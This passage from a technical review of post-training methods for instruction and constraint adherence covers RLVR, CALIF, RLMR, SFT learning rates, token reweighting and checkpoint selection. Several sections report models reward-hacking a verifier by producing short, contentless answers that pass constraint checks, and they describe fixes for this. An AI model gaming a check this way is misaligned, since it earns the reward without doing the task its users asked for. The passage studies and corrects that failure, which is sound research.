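Constraints about individual words, such as using only words whose lengths are prime numbers, had the largest gains in adherence but also the largest losses of quality, and the responses to them became much shorter. A short response has fewer words that can break such a rule, so shortening is an easy way to earn the reward.

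Released models show a similar change. In each of three pairs of OLMo 3 checkpoints, the version trained with RLVR met more IFBench constraints but had lower quality scores than the DPO version it started from. RLVR for those models also covered other tasks, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of rewarding constraints.

### What the judge is asked to score

The quality scores from both teams depend on the same judge prompt, which Pyatkin and colleagues wrote and Yoon and colleagues reused. The prompt includes the request without the constraint, but it instructs the judge to assess whether the response "meets the specified constraints" and to consider "how well it conforms to the constraints".

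A response that starts each item with "!?!?" may therefore look careless to the judge, even though the user asked for that format. Responses that ignore the constraint lack this oddity and could score higher as a result. The judging prompt also covers depth and creativity, which favor longer answers. All of these features would exaggerate the trade-off. A judge that saw the full prompt would give a fairer comparison.

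They probably don't create the whole effect. One-word answers to open questions are bad by any standard, and Yoon and colleagues also trained models that met more constraints than the originals with no drop in average quality. On three other tests, which score responses against detailed criteria, ordinary RLVR improved on the original models in only 14 of 45 comparisons. Those tests use different scoring methods, so the problem isn't confined to one prompt.

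### A reward that limits how unusual an answer can be

Yoon and colleagues designed a corrected reward, called CALIF, around the part of the Bayes decomposition that a verifier leaves out, namely how probable a response would be if the request had no constraint. They measure this as the average log-probability per token under a frozen copy of the model from before RLVR:

$$\ell(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

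Here $x$ is the request alone, $y$ is the response and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen model. Before training starts, that model writes one response to the full prompt and another to the request without its constraint. The scores of these two responses, $\ell_0$ and $\ell_1$, become the lower and upper limits of a target range. If $v$ is the share of constraints that a new response satisfies, its reward is

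$$r = \begin{cases} v & \text{if } \ell(y) < \ell_0 \\ v + 0.1 & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell(y) \le \ell_1 \text{ and } v > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the limits for the bread dough question are −1.5 and −0.8. A compliant answer at −1.1 gets a reward of 1.1. A compliant but strange or empty answer at −4 gets 1, without the bonus. A passage that repeats one phrase may be highly predictable, at −0.3, and gets nothing even if it meets the word limit. Sometimes the constrained response is the more probable of the two. There is then no target range, and the model gets the plain verifier reward up to $\ell_1$ and nothing above it.

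Even a bonus of 0.1 can strongly affect training, because standard GRPO divides each response's distance from its group's average reward by the group's standard deviation. If eight responses all comply and four earn the bonus, the rewards of 1.1 and 1 become +1 and −1, the same difference as between passing and failing in an evenly split group. But while half the group is still failing, a thin compliant answer is reinforced nearly as strongly as a good one. This may be why CALIF still lowered quality slightly, by 0.28 points, on prompts where a model went from failing to passing.

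Across the five settings, CALIF raised average adherence from 26.98% to 34.64% and left average quality at 4.59, close to its original level. The gain in adherence was about 43% of the gain from ordinary RLVR, so a developer who cares only about passing the verifier would still prefer the ordinary reward. On the tests with detailed criteria, CALIF improved on the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons.

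The results for the smallest model show why the range needs both limits:

| Qwen3-1.7B, no reasoning | Adherence | Quality | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.22% | 3.98 | 485 |
| Verifier reward only | 41.44% | 2.16 | 152 |
| CALIF | 28.78% | 4.01 | 550 |
| CALIF without the lower limit | 43.00% | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper limit | 30.67% | 3.51 | 780 |
| Larger bonus for more probable text | 36.78% | 1.91 | 1,677 |

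Without the lower limit, empty answers also get the bonus, and the model behaves much as it does under the plain verifier reward. Without the upper limit, its text becomes longer and more predictable. These differences don't show up in average quality, since the model with 106-token answers and the one with 1,677-token answers both score around 2.

#### A stronger penalty for leaving the original model

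The standard way to limit damage in RLVR is to subtract a penalty based on the KL divergence between the trained model and the original. Yoon and colleagues tested whether a heavier penalty could substitute for CALIF. At 50 times its usual weight, the penalty restored the 1.7B model's quality to 3.98 but removed 96% of the improvement in adherence, which rose only from 22.22% to 23.00%.

The KL penalty discourages all changes alike, whether a 62-word answer becomes a good 30-word one or an empty one. CALIF scores each response without regard to the constraint and leaves the model free to move toward any compliant answer within a normal range.

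Stopping SFT early or lowering its learning rate is a similarly blunt way to stay near the original model. Early stopping may still keep much of the gain in adherence, because the first epoch or two usually brings most of it. But if the fine-tuned answers are thin because the training responses are thin, fewer epochs would probably reduce both the loss of quality and the gain in adherence.

### Adding a separate reward for quality

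A reward model can provide the missing measure of quality. Pyatkin and colleagues added 1 to the reward of responses that passed at least some constraints and scored above 7 on a general reward model, and subtracted 0.5 from passing responses that scored lower. The trained model scored 31.6 on AlpacaEval 2, close to the original 33.5. It scored 86.1 on IFEval, keeping nearly half the gain on familiar constraints, and 30 on IFBench, keeping only about a quarter of the gain on new ones.

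Rewarding quality alone has the opposite problem. In *RLMR*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B for creative writing with a writing reward model, a language model that checked constraints, or both. Their WriteEval score is the share of responses that a judge preferred to the best of six strong models' answers. ComplexBench and IFEval measure constraint adherence.

| Reward | WriteEval | ComplexBench | IFEval |
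|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 3.93% | 74.78% | 83.36% |
| Writing only | 7.95% | 68.42% | 80.41% |
| Constraints only | 1.24% | 83.94% | 82.77% |
| Simple average of both | 6.40% | 73.91% | 84.04% |
| RLMR | 11.56% | 79.04% | 86.65% |

With the writing reward alone, responses grew to more than 1,400 tokens and the model broke more constraints. The constraint reward cut the already low WriteEval score by two thirds. It also did not improve the IFEval score, so its success on ComplexBench may reflect the kind of constraints that the checking model handled well.

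The simple average works poorly because a beautifully written response can outscore its group even if it breaks a rule. RLMR sets the penalty separately for each group so that this can't happen. Suppose three responses score 8, 7 and 4 for writing, and only the 8 violates a constraint. To put it at least one point below the group's new average, the penalty has to be

$$\delta = \frac{3 \times 8 + 3 \times 1 - 19}{3 - 1} = 4$$

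where 19 is the sum of the scores and the denominator is the number of compliant responses. The 8 becomes a 4 and the average falls to 5. Only the compliant response with a score of 7 is now above average, so training favors it over both the rule-breaker and the weak answer. RLMR beat the original model on both quality and adherence, which suggests that the original was not at the limit of what it could do on either.

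*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues, 2026) reports the same failure at a larger scale, in a production system at the Russian company T-Tech, which adapted Qwen3-32B to serve more than 200 internal applications. Its engineers reviewed 2,500 responses from the company's platform and judged the main failure in 37.9% of them to be a broken format or another missed instruction. SFT on a mixture of tasks slightly raised the model's score on a Russian version of IFEval, from 0.770 to 0.787. The same run raised its score on the company's own test of overall quality from 59.49 to 66.00, so there was no trade-off at this stage.

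The engineers then trained a copy of the model with a verifier reward, and it soon learned to write minimal responses with no real content. To correct this, they penalized responses that passed the verifier but received a lower reward-model score than a stronger model's average for the same prompt. The corrected version scored 0.827 on the Russian IFEval. Its overall quality on the company's test was 64.34, slightly below the SFT model, but it beat the SFT model on a public Russian test. Tsymboi and colleagues then merged its weights with those of two other specialized copies, which raised quality to 69.57 but lowered the IFEval score to 0.799, losing most of the gain in adherence.

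### From rewards to example responses

During RLVR, a model can come upon empty answers, such as 11-word explanations of bread dough, and shift to them entirely if they pass more reliably. SFT trains on fixed examples instead, so a model that has learned them well gives empty answers only about as often as the examples contain them. The developer can lower that share by removing bad examples before training starts.

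The quality losses under RLVR are therefore a poor predictor of the effects of extra SFT epochs. Repeating good examples may make a model rigid or overconfident, but it doesn't reward an 11-word answer that isn't among them.

The verifier's blind spot does carry over when developers use a verifier to choose training examples. A common method is to have a model write many responses, keep those that pass and train on them. The filter accepts "config" as readily as a proper explanation. It also favors easy prompts. When Pyatkin and colleagues collected responses from five models, the best model met every constraint in only 26% of cases. Of the responses that met them all, 54% were for prompts with one constraint and 2% were for prompts with five. Training on such a set for more epochs would give a model plenty of practice at simple constraints but very little at combinations.

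Pyatkin and colleagues used these responses for DPO, which resembles SFT more than RLVR does because it also learns from a fixed set of responses. Starting from the same Tülu model, DPO scored 79.67 on IFEval and RLVR scored 89.65, but on IFBench they scored 29.3 and 30.6. In this comparison, learning from the model's own attempts helped much more with the familiar constraints in IFEval than with the new ones in IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues didn't publish quality scores for these runs, so it is unclear whether DPO avoided the empty answers.

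Developers should measure damage from SFT by comparing the original and fine-tuned models' answers to the same constrained prompt, because a prompted constraint can lower quality by itself. Before any further training, Llama 3.1 8B scored 8.89 for thoroughness without a constraint and 6.59 with one. If a fine-tuned version scored 6.4 under the same constraint, the drop from fine-tuning would be about 0.2 points. Comparing 6.4 with the unconstrained score of 8.89 would overstate the drop as about 2.5 points.

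## Experiments that try to keep adherence without the loss

Some of the losses attributed to constraints may come from how developers train the model. If a change in training removes a loss while adherence stays the same, the constraint did not require that loss. Few researchers have tested this with output constraints, so accuracy on the trained task often has to serve as a proxy for adherence.

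### A lower learning rate

The simplest change is to lower the learning rate. In *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models of three to four billion parameters on about 10,100 medical calculations. Each prompt contains a patient note, asks for a result such as a risk score, and requires the final answer in JSON. They compared a learning rate of 0.000001 with one five times higher, and kept the checkpoint with the best medical accuracy for each. The general score below is the average of IFEval, GSM8K and HumanEval, and all figures are averages over the three models.

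| Method | Medical, low rate | General, low rate | Medical, high rate | General, high rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 53.4% | 69.2% | 55.8% | 38.1% |
| Token reweighting (TALR) | 50.1% | 71.7% | 54.2% | 50.2% |
| Penalty on weight changes | 50.6% | 69.7% | 55.5% | 39.5% |
| Averaging with the original weights | 19.8% | 72.7% | 40.1% | 64.4% |
| LoRA | 18.1% | 49.0% | 26.6% | 48.3% |

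With ordinary SFT, the lower learning rate reduced medical accuracy by 2.4 points compared with the higher rate, but general ability was 31 points higher. One model, Gemma3-4B, did better on both at the lower rate. Most of the general loss at the higher rate was therefore not necessary for learning the task. This agrees with the run by O'Neill and colleagues in which a constant learning rate lowered IFEval scores further.

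Some loss probably remained at the low learning rate. Averaging Gemma's fine-tuned weights with its original ones raised its general score from 67.3% to 76.4% but removed more than half of the medical accuracy. The LoRA results are a poor guide to how well LoRA can work, because the experiments used the same learning rates for LoRA and full fine-tuning, and Thinking Machines found that LoRA needs a rate about ten times higher.

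IFEval makes up a third of the general score, so the benefit for new constraints alone is unknown. The team also didn't score the quality of open-ended answers.

#### Why smaller steps might help

Lin and colleagues explain the result with a bound on how much worse the model gets at predicting general text. Let $\Delta$ be the improvement in log loss that a developer wants on the new task, and $\lambda$ the size of each step in the model's predictions. Under their assumptions,

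$$\text{general loss increase} \le k_1\Delta + k_2\Delta^2\lambda$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend on the model and the data. The second term comes from side effects that grow with the square of the step size. If training has to move the predictions a total distance $D$ in $T$ equal steps, these side effects add up to something proportional to

$$T\left(\frac{D}{T}\right)^2 = \frac{D^2}{T}$$

Taking ten times as many steps, each a tenth as large, therefore causes a tenth of the side effects. The first term, $k_1\Delta$, doesn't shrink with smaller steps.

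The bound supports smaller steps, but it doesn't show that the same examples can be reused for more epochs. The proof assumes that every step moves the model toward the true distribution of good responses, while repeated passes over 1,000 examples increasingly move it toward those particular responses.

In a related bound, the largest safe step is proportional to $1/\sqrt{s}$, where $s$ is the number of surprising tokens per example, meaning tokens to which the model gives a low probability. Responses with a quarter as many surprising tokens would therefore allow steps twice as large. In a product-classification task, the higher learning rate did little extra harm when the model trained only on short labels, without reasoning. The same idea may explain why training on self-generated responses does less damage to other tasks. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token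 Learning* (2025) links this benefit to the responses having fewer surprising tokens.

### Less weight on surprising tokens

TALR, the token reweighting method in the table, applies this idea to ordinary examples. It multiplies the loss on each token by

$$w = \max(p^{1/\tau},\ 0.01)$$

where $p$ is the model's current probability for the correct token and $\tau$ is the median loss of the responses in the batch. With $\tau = 0.5$, a token with a probability of 0.9 keeps 81% of its weight and one with a probability of 0.1 keeps only 1%. The model recalculates the weights at every step, so a token gains influence as it becomes less surprising.

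At the high learning rate, TALR raised the general score by 12 points and lowered medical accuracy by 1.7 points. That is a good trade-off, but ordinary SFT at the low rate scored much higher on general ability and less than a point lower on the medical task. At the low rate, TALR raised the general score by 2.5 points and lowered medical accuracy by 3.3. It therefore makes sense for a developer to try a lower learning rate before a new loss function.

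*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses entropy instead. It gives less weight to tokens where the model is already nearly certain what comes next, because an example that contradicts a confident prediction can force a large and damaging change to the model. A surprising token keeps its influence where the model is undecided. This could suit constraint training better than TALR, since a response written without commas will contain many slightly unusual words that the model still needs to learn, but there is no evidence on this for either method.

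### Dropping the examples that overfit first

A lower learning rate slows all learning equally, but some constraints take much longer to learn than others. A model may learn a JSON schema long before it can control length, so in a mixture of the two, any number of epochs will be too many for the schema or too few for length control.

Koh, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *MSFT*, propose a way to give each part of a mixture its own stopping point:

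1. Train on all the parts for a set period, recording the validation accuracy of each part every quarter of an epoch.
2. Find the part whose accuracy peaked earliest.
3. Return to the checkpoint where that happened and remove that part from the mixture.
4. Continue training on the remaining parts, and repeat until none are left.

If every part is still improving at the end of a period, training simply continues.

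The team tested mSFT on ten sets of questions about science, common sense, language and mathematics, with 1,800 examples of each. When they trained Qwen3 8B on the full mixture, accuracy peaked after 1.25 epochs on one set of algebra problems and after 2.75 epochs on a set of science questions. Removing one part of the mixture shifted the best stopping points of the others by 0.91 epochs on average across models, which is why mSFT rolls back and searches again instead of finding all the peaks in one run.

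Average accuracy across six models was 61.9% with ordinary SFT and 63.7% with mSFT. The two weakest models gained 2.7 and 4.4 points, while the other four gained between 0.6 and 1.2. A simpler version, which found every peak in one run and then retrained with those stopping points, reached 63.4%, so much of the benefit didn't depend on the repeated search.

Even these gains may be slightly overstated, because Koh and colleagues report the best checkpoint's accuracy on the same validation questions they used to choose it. Ordinary SFT had the same advantage, but mSFT involves more choices and so has more chances to benefit from luck.

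The results support the idea that some overfitting comes from giving different tasks the same number of passes. The team didn't test whether mSFT preserves constraint adherence. Removing part of the training data usually caused the model to forget a little of what it had learned from that part. For a mixture of constraints, it might be safer to keep a few JSON examples after the model has learned the schema than to remove them all.

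### Loss on the instructions

An older proposal is to compute the loss on the prompt as well as the response. In *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024), Shi, Yang and colleagues did this, so that the loss on one example becomes

$$L = -\log p(x,c) - \log p(y \mid x,c)$$

with $x$ the request, $c$ the constraint and $y$ the response. They found the change most useful when instructions were long and responses short, or when there were few training examples, and attributed the gains to less overfitting.

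The added term rewards the model for predicting the words "in at most 50 words", and its value is the same whether the response has 30 words or 300, so it can't directly teach the model to keep to the limit. At best, it gives the model more varied text to learn from and makes it harder for the model to fit only the responses.

That benefit depends on the prompts differing from one another. With prompts as long as those in Baseten's support examples, responses would make up only 3% of the tokens in the loss. If most of each prompt was the same text, the model would soon memorize it, and including it in the loss would do little to prevent overfitting.

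### A penalty on certainty

Other losses aim to preserve variety. Chen, Liu and Meng (2026), in *SED-SFT*, add a penalty at positions where several next tokens are plausible:

$$L_t = -\log p + M_t\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the correct token. The switch $M_t$ is 1 when the model's two most likely tokens have a combined probability below a threshold, and 0 otherwise. With the best settings, the threshold initially selects about 30% of positions. Arithmetic symbols and fixed phrases, where variety would mostly produce errors, are usually not selected.

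The derivative shows how strong the penalty is. With $M_t = 1$,

$$\frac{dL_t}{dp} = -\frac{1}{p} + 2p - 1$$

At $p = 0.9$ this is −0.31, compared with −1.11 for ordinary SFT, so the push toward certainty is less than a third as strong. But the derivative stays negative until $p = 1$, so the training loss is still lowest when the model is completely certain. The penalty also stops applying once the top two tokens pass the threshold. It slows the loss of variety, but enough epochs could probably still cause that loss.

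The team fine-tuned two models on 20,000 mathematics examples and then trained them with GRPO. The table gives average accuracy on eight mathematics tests for Llama 3.2 3B. Self-BLEU measures how much a model's responses overlap in wording, so a lower score means more varied responses.

| Loss used for SFT | Accuracy after SFT | Accuracy after GRPO | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.3% | 35.7% | 43.1 |
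| SED-SFT | 22.0% | 37.7% | 35.6 |
| GEM (encourages variety at every token) | 20.6% | 32.7% | 38.5 |
| DFT (weights tokens by confidence) | 25.4% | 31.0% | 51.3 |

SED-SFT made responses more varied with almost no loss of accuracy, but accuracy improved only after reinforcement learning. The second model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, lost one point after SFT and gained 1.2 after GRPO. These results suggest that SFT can preserve more variety without much loss of accuracy, at least in mathematics. The size of the gain after reinforcement learning is less certain, because it shrank from 2.06 points to 0.03 when Chen and colleagues excluded 80% of positions instead of 70%, and they seem to have chosen the best setting using the same tests on which they report results.

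DFT gave the highest accuracy after SFT, but the least variety and the lowest accuracy after GRPO. Like TALR, it favors tokens that the model already rates as likely. A method that protects general ability may therefore make responses more alike, so developers who need general ability and varied responses should measure both.

### Choosing a checkpoint

All these methods still require deciding when to stop training. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) shows that validation loss can be a very poor guide to this on a small dataset. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, using 1,000 questions with one to four example solutions each. They planned runs of three, five or seven epochs and tested the checkpoint from every epoch on 3,000 other questions.

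Validation loss was lowest after the first epoch in 10 of the 11 runs that recorded it, but the checkpoint with the highest task success in these runs always came from the third epoch or later. Choosing checkpoints by loss would have lowered task success by 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points. The full results cover 12 runs, and in one of them task success peaked at the second epoch, but only by 0.1 points.

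In the seven-epoch run with one solution per question, task success rose from 45.4% to 51.7% over the first three epochs, then stayed between 51.1% and 52.1%. Each figure has a 95% confidence interval of about 1.8 points either way, so the differences after the third epoch are too small to show which epoch was best. Part of the early improvement may come from better adherence to format, since a badly formed search request uses up one of the model's five turns.

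#### How small validation sets exaggerate the benefit

When checkpoints are nearly equal, the highest score is often due to luck. For a model with a true accuracy of 50%, the standard error is 8.8 points on 32 questions and 2.9 on 300. If ten checkpoints were equally good and their errors independent, the top scorer would on average score about 1.5 standard errors above its true accuracy, or 14 points with 32 questions and four with 300. The actual overestimate is smaller, because checkpoints from the same run tend to get the same questions right.

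Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured the gain from choosing a run's best checkpoint instead of its last, across 75 training runs on mathematics and common-sense questions. For each run, they split the test questions in half and picked the checkpoint that did best on one half. The chosen checkpoint scored 1.33 points higher than the last one on that half and 0.05 points higher on the other half.

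In 60 mathematics runs, using about 300 validation examples instead of 32 to choose a checkpoint improved its accuracy on new questions by 0.32 points. The chosen checkpoint was still only 0.01 points more accurate than the last one, with a confidence interval from −0.33 to 0.35. Choosing by validation loss was 0.70 points worse than keeping the last checkpoint.

The Wikipedia results fit this pattern. Selecting checkpoints by task success gained little over using the last checkpoint, which was 0.3 points behind the best on average and within 1.2 points of it in all 12 runs. The method looks more valuable when compared with selecting by validation loss.

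Keeping the last checkpoint is therefore a reasonable default when a developer cares only about the trained task and has planned a sensible number of epochs. However, Chang and colleagues did not test abilities outside the trained subject, where O'Neill and colleagues found the largest losses from later epochs.

### A stopping rule for 1,000 examples

No one has tested the rule described here. It is an inference from these studies, and the scores in the example are invented.

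Suppose a developer has 1,000 good examples of answers in at most 50 words, and a model that already follows instructions well. With a batch size of 16, an epoch is only 63 updates, so it is practical to train separate models for one, two, three and four epochs, each with a low learning rate and a complete schedule.

The developer also collects 400 new requests with the word limit and 500 prompts with other constraints, such as comma bans and schemas. These need no example answers because a program can check the responses. The original model and all four fine-tuned models answer every prompt.

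To measure quality, a judge compares each fine-tuned model's answer with the original model's answer to the same word-limited request. The judge sees the two answers unlabeled and in random order. The comparison uses only the requests where both answers meet the limit, about 240 in this example, so that an answer can't win by being too long. The judge should not be the model that wrote the training examples, and people should check a sample of its decisions.

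Because the models answer the same prompts, the developer can calculate a paired confidence interval. If $b$ is the share of prompts that only the new model passes, $c$ the share that only the old model passes, and $n$ the number of prompts, the change is $d = b - c$ and its approximate 95% interval is

$$d \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{b + c - d^2}{n}}$$

Say the two-epoch model meets the word limit on 40 prompts where the one-epoch model fails, and fails on 12 where the one-epoch model succeeds. The change is 7 points, with an interval from 3.5 to 10.5. The full results might look like this, with intervals in parentheses:

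| Epochs | Word limit met | Change from the previous row, in points | Other constraints, change from the original model, in points | Quality comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | | | |
| 1 | 84% | +22 (17 to 27) | −1 (−3.6 to 1.6) | 54% (48% to 60%) |
| 2 | 91% | +7 (3.5 to 10.5) | −2 (−4.9 to 0.9) | 53% (47% to 59%) |
| 3 | 92.5% | +1.5 (−1.0 to 4.0) | −6 (−9.2 to −2.8) | 51% (45% to 57%) |
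| 4 | 93% | +0.5 (−1.8 to 2.8) | −10 (−13.6 to −6.4) | 47% (41% to 53%) |

Before looking at the scores, the developer decides how much loss is acceptable. In this example, adherence to other constraints may drop by at most 5 points, and the model must win at least 45% of quality comparisons. The developer adds an epoch only if it clearly improves adherence to the word limit and the intervals rule out a loss beyond either threshold. The developer stops at two epochs because the third brings no clear gain on the word limit, and the drop on other constraints could be as large as 9 points.

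Even if the interval includes zero, the third epoch could still add as many as 4 points. If a gain of that size matters, the developer needs more prompts, and four times as many would halve the width of the interval. If adherence is still clearly rising at four epochs and the other scores haven't dropped, the range of epochs was too short, which is quite likely with a very low learning rate. If the other scores drop too low before adherence is high enough, a lower rate or more varied instructions are better options than another epoch. A developer whose model will only write 50-word answers can ignore the scores on other constraints.

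The chosen model then needs another test, on prompts that weren't used to choose it. Repeating the two-epoch and three-epoch runs with another random seed would also help, because the intervals reflect only the choice of prompts. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, the standard deviation of IFEval scores across seeds was up to 2.6 points, more than the gain from the third epoch in this example.
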